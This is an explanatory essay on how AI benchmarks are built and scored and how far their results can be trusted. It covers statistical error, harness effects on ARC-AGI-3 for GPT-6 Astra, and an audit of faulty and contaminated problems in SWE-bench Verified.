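# AI evaluations: repeatable tests, real-world reliability and the measurement of progress

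## What an evaluation is and what makes it repeatable and informative

An evaluation of an AI system is a test that other people can repeat because the tasks, the way of running the system and the scoring rule are all fixed. A benchmark is an evaluation that compares many systems on the same tasks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and writes that they became popular in the late 1980s, when pattern recognition turned into machine learning. He adds that technology executives now report their companies' benchmark results to shareholders.

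Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions or write software. An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Nobody can tell from how either is built what it will be able to do, so people have to test it. *Benchmarking Culture* (Recht, 2026) defines an evaluation as a measurement of the difference between what people have said they expect of a system and how it performs, a definition that Benjamin Recht and Deb Raji adapted from the evaluation of social programmes. On that view, testers should report the expectation as well as the score.

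### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has four parts: tasks, a harness, a scorer and a summary figure. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, is simple enough that we can follow one question from start to finish. An invented question in the same style is "A baker fills 7 boxes in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, with 12 rolls in each. How many rolls has she packed?" The task consists of this question and the stored answer, 144.

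The harness is the software around the model. It puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to show the working and finish with a number. It also controls whether the model can call a calculator and how much text it can write. The model returns a paragraph that ends "144 rolls". The scorer, here a short program, picks out the last number in the reply and awards 1 if it matches the stored answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The summary figure is the average of these scores over the whole set.

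Any of these steps can change the score even when the model stays the same. For example, a reply that ends "twelve dozen" earns nothing even though its arithmetic is right. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator, because it wanted to test reasoning rather than long multiplication, but did not build the calculator into the benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that scores can therefore differ between testing set-ups. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × (7 + 5), which the scorer would evaluate.

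### Repeatability, validity and relevance

Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone runs the same test again under the same conditions. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. A test is relevant to real use if its tasks resemble the work people will give the system, so that the score predicts how well the system will do that work.

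A test can be repeatable without measuring the ability it is meant to measure or predicting performance in real work. The American mathematics competition AIME, for example, has whole-number answers that a program can check without any judgement. If a developer published a score on a few hundred AIME problems as a measure of numerical calculation, another laboratory with the same harness would get nearly the same score. But students sit AIME without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are manageable by hand. Bean and colleagues use this case to show how a borrowed exam can mislead, because success on such problems would not predict success on larger numbers. The score is therefore weak evidence of calculation ability in general, and weaker still of performance in an accounts department, where the figures are awkward and the difficulty often lies in finding out which of them to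 add.

The mismatch can arise even without careless borrowing. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras et al., 2020) studied ImageNet, the most influential benchmark in computer vision, and showed how noisy data collection can make a benchmark differ systematically from the real task it stands for.

### How much of a score is chance

A system answers 500 questions and gets 80% of them right. With p for the success rate and n for the number of questions, the standard error, which is the expected size of the chance error in the score, is

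SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the result is 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point takes about 6,100 questions, roughly twelve times as many.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody has written down, and the confidence interval is for the system's average score over that pool. Two runs on the same 500 questions should agree more closely than the interval suggests, because they share their questions. Close agreement between them does not prove that a different 500 questions would have given the same score.

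The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent of one another, which is often false. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages of text. If a model misreads a passage, it will probably miss several of the questions on it, so those questions carry less information than the same number on unrelated passages. A clustered standard error corrects for this. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, here a passage, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds those products to the variance. The more closely scores within a passage are correlated, the larger the standard error becomes. With perfect correlation each passage counts as a single observation, and with none the standard error is unchanged. Miller computed both versions on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP the standard error rose from 0.44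 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. On MGSM, which puts the same school maths problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation from measuring one. Suppose system A scores 80% and system B 83% on the same 500 questions. Both are right or both are wrong on 465 of them, B alone is right on 25, and A alone is right on 10. If the analyst treats the two scores as separate measurements, the difference is 3 points plus or minus 4.8, which is compatible with no difference. Taking the difference on each question (1, 0 or −1) and computing the standard error of those differences narrows the margin to 2.3 points, so the interval excludes zero. This requires no extra questions, and Miller calls it a "free" reduction in variance. It works whenever two models tend to get the same questions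 right.

He compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on each of two tests, one of which is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. After the paired analysis, with clustering where needed, Galleon's lead on MATH is the only one that chance does not easily explain, even though counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

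Testers can also ask each question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from this randomness and a part that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Averaging K answers per question divides the first part by K but leaves the second unchanged. In his example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. An analyst who treats ten answers to each of 500 questions as answers to 5,000 separate questions will therefore report a confidence interval that is too narrow. Repeats cannot fix a wrong answer key or a poorly chosen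 task, but they do show how consistent the system is. One measure of this consistency is pass^k, the probability that the system succeeds in all of k runs at the same task.

Some testers try to remove randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how freely it departs from the most likely next word. Miller advises against this unless the low setting is what they are studying. If true-or-false questions have one-word answers, a question the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it got right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This moves the noise from the answers, where repeated runs could reduce it, to the differences between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. The average score may also shift. In one of Miller's examples, it rises from 67% to 75% without any change in the model.

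Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points between two models four times out of five, with a 5% rate of false alarms. (He uses a variance of 1/9 for the question-level differences, but his own formula gives 1/12 for the correlation of one half that he assumes between the models, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.) The calculation leaves out randomness in the answers. Including it raises the requirement above 3,600 when each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question. Miller also calculates that a test of 198 questions can reliably detect only gaps of 13 points or more with one answer per question, or 7.5 points or more with ten. On a test of that size, a lead of one or two points, the kind that launch announcements highlight, is weak evidence that one model is better.

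### Where a test can tell systems apart

In the comparison of A and B, 465 of the 500 questions contributed nothing to the difference in their scores because both systems got them right or both got them wrong. A test is informative only where the systems being compared sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

A score of 99% on 500 questions is precise, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point, far smaller than at 80%. But if rival systems also score 99%, the test can no longer rank them. Testers call this saturation, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated. The article attributes this to conditions that many reasoning tests shared, namely text-only tasks, easy grading, and problems that a human expert can do in a few hours and still do better than a machine. It recommends dropping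 at least one of those conditions.

Low scores can also mislead. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers tried each candidate question on leading AI models and discarded it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The first published scores were low partly because of this filtering. The filtering leaves room for scores to rise as models improve, but it makes the starting score a poor estimate of how much the models knew.

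Evaluators could keep collecting new questions that the latest models fail, indefinitely, as the old ones become easy. Hardt's research group has studied such "dynamic benchmarks" mathematically, and *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress under them can stall after a few rounds.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

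The largest systematic check of how well published benchmarks meet these standards is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each one, they answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions its creators drew.

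Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts with competing definitions or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". So only about four in ten benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and just over half offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most articles a reader could not tell from the analysis whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance would explain.

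These numbers are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers coded the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Whether an article contains error bars is much less a matter of opinion than whether a definition is "contested", and 16% is low enough that the share would still be small after a good deal of miscoding. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024, before much of the recent work on agents.

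The reviewers turned their findings into eight recommendations. Creators of a benchmark should define the ability precisely and break it into parts if it has them. They should measure only that ability, for example by checking whether a model failed at the reasoning or at the required output format. They should sample tasks that represent the whole range, and acknowledge the limits of any older dataset they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, by keeping some questions private. They should also use statistics when comparing models, study the errors, and argue openly for the validity of the test. Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably helped scores rise. They question the step from "grade-school mathematics" to "logical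 reasoning", which the scores alone do not justify.

### Trusting a ranking and trusting a score

Hardt accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and transfer poorly to the real world, but he still thinks they have worked. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data locked away, but they put it on the internet and competed on the same examples for years. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. His main example is ImageNet, on which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. It supported steady improvement for nearly a decade, and the neural networks that won on it displaced rival methods.

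Researchers who tune their models on the same photographs year after year may produce models that work well only on those photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new set of 10,000 images. The researchers took the images from Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

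Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The model that had led the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error cannot account for that, since with 10,000 images it comes to about a point either way. The order of the models, however, hardly changed. The old leader came third and the model that had been fourth came first, in a near tie, while AlexNet, the network that began the boom in 2012, was 64th on both lists. The new scores followed the old ones along a straight line:

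new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model at 80% on the old images would get about 69% on the new ones, and a model at 70% would get about 58%. A 10-point gain on the old images thus corresponds to a gain of about 11 points on the new ones, a slope above 1. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old photographs, the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most, and the slope should have been below 1. The paper acknowledges that tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount, which its data cannot exclude. But the damaging kind of overfitting, in which apparent progress is an illusion, did not occur.

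Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, and an experiment supports it. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels, which differed only in how often workers had picked each image as an example of its category. Average accuracy was 2 points above the original test on the set with the most frequently picked images, and 12 points below it on the set that best matched the original by this measure. A detail of data cleaning that few readers of a results table would ask about moved scores by 14 points, roughly the range that covered nearly all the neural networks in the study.

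A simple model shows how the ranking of systems can survive such a shift. Each system has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², average accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Raising μ lowers every score, but the system with the higher s stays ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes there is only one kind of skill. If one system is better at algebra and another at geometry, changing the mix of questions can reverse their order.

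The rankings of image classifiers have proved surprisingly stable. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. The main network designs of the ImageNet years, trained from scratch on the new dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks have reliably given science rankings, but not scores.

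Language models do not meet the condition of training from scratch, because their developers have already trained them on huge collections of internet text, and outsiders do not know what was in them. A weaker model may score well because it has seen more material that resembles the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same preparation by training each on the same examples of the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives some support to the idea that unequal preparation distorts rankings. Without adaptation, models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, a related mathematics test. After the models were adapted to each task, which needed no extra training data, the two rankings agreed much better. This evidence covers only one pair of tests in a single subject. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a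 few weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

Recht is more pessimistic than Hardt about what follows. He thinks general-purpose systems have become consumer products, that people will judge them by deciding whether to pay for them, and that no leaderboard will settle how good they are. But sales are hardly a better measure of ability, since they also depend on price and marketing, and nobody can repeat them as a test.

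Someone choosing between two models for the same job needs only their order, provided that the gap is larger than chance would explain and the test resembles the job. Someone deciding whether a model may answer patients without supervision needs an accurate score, because even the best available model may fail too often. Claims that a machine has reached human level also depend on the score, so they are subject to the sensitivity to task selection that the ImageNet replication showed. The pace of progress is harder still to measure because it depends on the gaps between successive models' scores. On ImageNet, a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a 1.1-point gain on the new one. When Recht and colleagues repeated the replication with CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, a one-point gain corresponded to 1.7 points.

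## One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of AI systems, published two results on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same games and under the same scoring rule. Changing the harness moved its score by 37 points, compared with the 14 points that ImageNet scores moved when the same models were tested on photographs chosen by a different rule.

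### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games in which the player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of five keys, undoes a move or clicks a cell. Nothing changes until the player moves. A person sees the grid as a picture, and a model receives it as text. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge gained from reading would be of little help.

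The score depends on how many moves the player needs. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, ranked those who finished a level by their number of moves, and took roughly the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h moves and the model takes a moves, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and at about that point the foundation stops the attempt. Later levels weigh more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model finishes the first level at the human pace, finishes the next two with twice as many moves, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, although it completed three levels of five. A low average can therefore conceal a good deal of partial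 success.

The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten testers finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI has estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Developers can prepare for games they can see. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Earlier versions of the test gave the foundation another reason to keep games private. They used static puzzles that represent colours as numbers. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, its written reasoning gave the right colour for each number, though the prompt hadn't said which colours the numbers stood for. The foundation inferred that the model had seen many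 such puzzles in training, so it made ARC-AGI-3's private games different in kind from the public ones.

The foundation tests commercial models on half of the private games, called the Semi-Private set, and reserves the other 55 for its prize competition. To test these models, it has to send the Semi-Private games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time.

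### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The benchmark came out in March 2026. The best commercial model in the paper's April revision was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 0.50%. By July, its successor, Claude Opus 5, had reached 30.16%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with what the foundation calls its Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The three scores are comparable, and they show very fast improvement on this kind of task within half a year.

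The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what difference these features make. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8%, so its engineers looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory and found two problems. OpenAI's models think in private before they reply, and the harness threw this reasoning away after every move. The model could still read its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 grids.

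OpenAI's version kept the private reasoning from move to move. When the record grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. On the public games GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. That result does not transfer directly to the leaderboard, because the private games are different, and the foundation's own documents disagree about which set is harder. The April paper calls the public games easier, while the testing policy calls them harder. (Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, fit the paper better.)

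*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's results on the Semi-Private set with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
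| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness, and at lower cost. On this test, keeping what it had learned mattered far more than thinking longer about each move. The Provider Adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely differ between effort levels, while the Standard harness scores still vary with effort.

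The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six runs, and the score at maximum effort was 98.6%. The draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the lower figure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The choice of harness matters much more than the choice between these two numbers.

### Which score to use

The foundation originally wanted no harness results on its official leaderboard. It argued in April that a harness can contain its builders' intelligence, which is then mistaken for the model's. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, and then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

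That is a strong argument against harnesses that people write for a particular set of games. It is weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in its own products and offers to any developer. According to the website Noqta, François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, makes the same distinction and would forbid harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings open to every customer. The April paper predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would be built into the companies' models, as step-by-step reasoning already had been. Once such features are built in, a test that switches them off measures a product that few people use.

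But switching them on makes it harder to compare models from different companies, because companies' memory features differ and the score reflects them as well as the model. ARC Prize now reports both results. Its Standard harness tests models under the same conditions, so its score is the one to use for measuring Astra's lead over Opus 5. ARC Prize adds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter tests a model with the tools its developer designed for it, so its score is the relevant one for a customer deciding whether Astra could handle this sort of task.

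OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the Standard harness. A footnote said that Astra had run with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark, but it did not say that the other models had run without them. The Next Web, which had repeated OpenAI's comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous improvement.

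Opus 5 may also do much better with a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for the model using the vendor's open-source software, and The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Both companies have products to promote, and neither result comes from ARC Prize's controlled comparison. Still, the results make it doubtful that the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table is a useful measure of the difference between the two models.

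ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. The foundation calls this a step change in capability but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

### The same problem on other benchmarks

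Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports similar effects. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix real software bugs, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model, by up to 15. Like ARC Prize, Epoch AI concludes that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that estimating the best current systems can do requires using the leading commercial products.

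Simpler tests are less sensitive to configuration. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed this range to configuration, but Epoch AI had said that the differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of one unchanged set-up varied by about as much.

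The choice of company that runs the model can matter much more. Anyone with enough computing power can offer an open model, and several companies often offer the same one. Epoch AI sent the GPQA Diamond questions to the same models through different companies and averaged four runs for each. For GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scores ranged from around 80% with the best companies to below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. Some services returned empty or unfinished answers, some refused requests that came too fast, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, which it does not do when it publishes ordinary benchmark results. The spread therefore reflects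 unreliable service more than differences in what the models know. The problems were worst for new models, even though people want test results most urgently in the first days after a release.

Even the computer an agent works on can affect its score. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog's account of research at Anthropic, ordinary differences in computing resources can move results on agent tests by about two points, and by six in extreme cases. If the memory limit is too tight, a brief spike in use stops the program, and the agent fails the task for a reason unrelated to its ability. The blog advises distrusting leads of less than three points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

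### Why identical settings can give different answers

Two laboratories that use the same model, prompt, harness and machine may still get different answers, most obviously because the model generates text partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness but still does not guarantee the same text twice.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Companies process many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is, and a different batch size can make the chips add the same numbers in a different order. The order can change the total because computers round as they go. If we round every step to three significant figures, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total becomes 101. Real errors of this kind are far smaller, but if two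 words are almost equally likely, a tiny error can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. In a game, one different move leads to a different position and perhaps to a different result.

ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. The difference between the harnesses is large at every effort level, so it can't plausibly be due to chance. Chance may have contributed to Astra's odd Standard results, where it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, but it would take repeated runs to tell.

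How much would repetition help, given that it reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from randomness in the answers? Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how large that part is on programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, with two different prompts and five runs for each, and submitted all 15,840 answers to the site's automatic judge. The most that repetition can shrink the variance is by a factor of

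1 + (average variance between runs of the same problem) / (variance between problems)

The median value was 1.34, so even an infinite number of runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The largest reduction for any model would be 23%. Miller's illustrative example had allowed a much larger reduction. In the LeetCode data, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

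The study also measured the error from treating five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was only about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For predicting performance on the same 99 problems again, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

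Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to estimate how consistent a model is, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. They estimate that more repetition becomes worthwhile once a good new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer from the model, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They tested at a low temperature and asked for a single program each time, so the figures may not apply to agents that make hundreds of moves. A benchmark with more problems that a model solves only some of the time would gain more from repetition.

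### What a report has to state

In 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. It suspected different settings but could not trace the cause, because testers often leave out the prompt and the temperature. For others to repeat a test, its report has to give:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort and the dates of the runs;
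- the company that served the model and the programming interface (the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on one agent test between its own interface and a standard one);
- the full prompt, the temperature and the limit on the length of answers, with every exception (Zhou and colleagues list theirs model by model);
- the harness and its version, the tools it offers, and what it keeps, summarises or discards as the record grows;
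- the machine's memory, the time limits and any access to the web, where an agent might find the answers;
- the version of the task set and the number of tasks that ran (for two of its models OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because of technical difficulties);
- the scoring rule, including the identity of any second model that grades the answers or plays the part of a customer;
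- the number of runs, the treatment of errors, and whether the published figure is an average or the best of several;
- the limits on moves, text and money, and any departure from them (ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more).

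## SWE-bench Verified: how a standard coding test lost its value

Even when a report lists every test setting, the score can mislead if the scorer rejects right answers or the model has already seen them. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became the usual measure of progress in AI coding. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

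### From a bug report to a task

Open-source programmers keep their code in public, often on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault describes it in an "issue". Somebody then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a "pull request" (PR). The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. A good pull request also contains tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

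To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase 438,000 lines. The model has to write a patch without seeing the tests used to score it. The scorer applies the patch and runs the "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the fault is fixed, and the "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that the rest of the program still works. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved.

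One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any working repair will pass. But programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, not to judge other people's solutions to the same problem.

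### The 500 problems

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in one go instead of working as an agent. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, it solved only 4.8%. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%, and OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining tasks were impossible.

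OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The programmer who resolved the issue decided to phase the setting out and added a warning about this. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, even though the issue doesn't mention one.

OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a rating of 2 or more from even one developer. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining 540 or so became SWE-bench Verified. Most are small repairs. The developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more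 than an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one with the same harness. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. In July 2025 an agent written in 100 lines of Python reached 65%, according to the SWE-bench website. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit of February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or flaws in the tasks.

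### What the audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

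The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a "narrow" test, which requires details of the original solution that nobody could infer from the issue. In a problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests load a function called get_annotation. The issue doesn't mention that name, so an otherwise correct patch that gives the function any other name fails. Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One pull request in SymPy fixed three separate issues, but the benchmark gives the model only one of them and tests all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

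The headline percentage is easy to misread, because it refers to the 138 problems and not to the 500:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 faulty problems

82/500 ≈ 16% of the whole set

If nobody could pass those 82 problems by fixing the fault as described, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that. A model that scored 92% would have passed at least 42 of the faulty problems by guessing or remembering what the tests required. This limit is approximate, because OpenAI described some of the 82 as extremely difficult rather than impossible. But a higher score near the top of the scale is poor evidence of greater skill.

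The rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble solving, and these are more likely to be faulty because faulty tests are one reason strong models fail. If the rate held across the whole set, 297 problems would reject correct solutions, and scores of 80% would be very hard to explain. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the set was flawed. The audit found 82 faulty problems, so the share is at least 16%, although all 82 had passed the 2024 screening.

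OpenAI's engineers did not review the problems that o3 solved, so they would have missed most cases of the opposite fault, in which a test is so weak that a wrong patch passes and the problem counts as solved.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The problem's tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not ask for. In its private reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was 4.1). The record score had risen by 6 points, or 30 problems, in six months, so these 31 faulty problems would be enough to account for a gain of that size.

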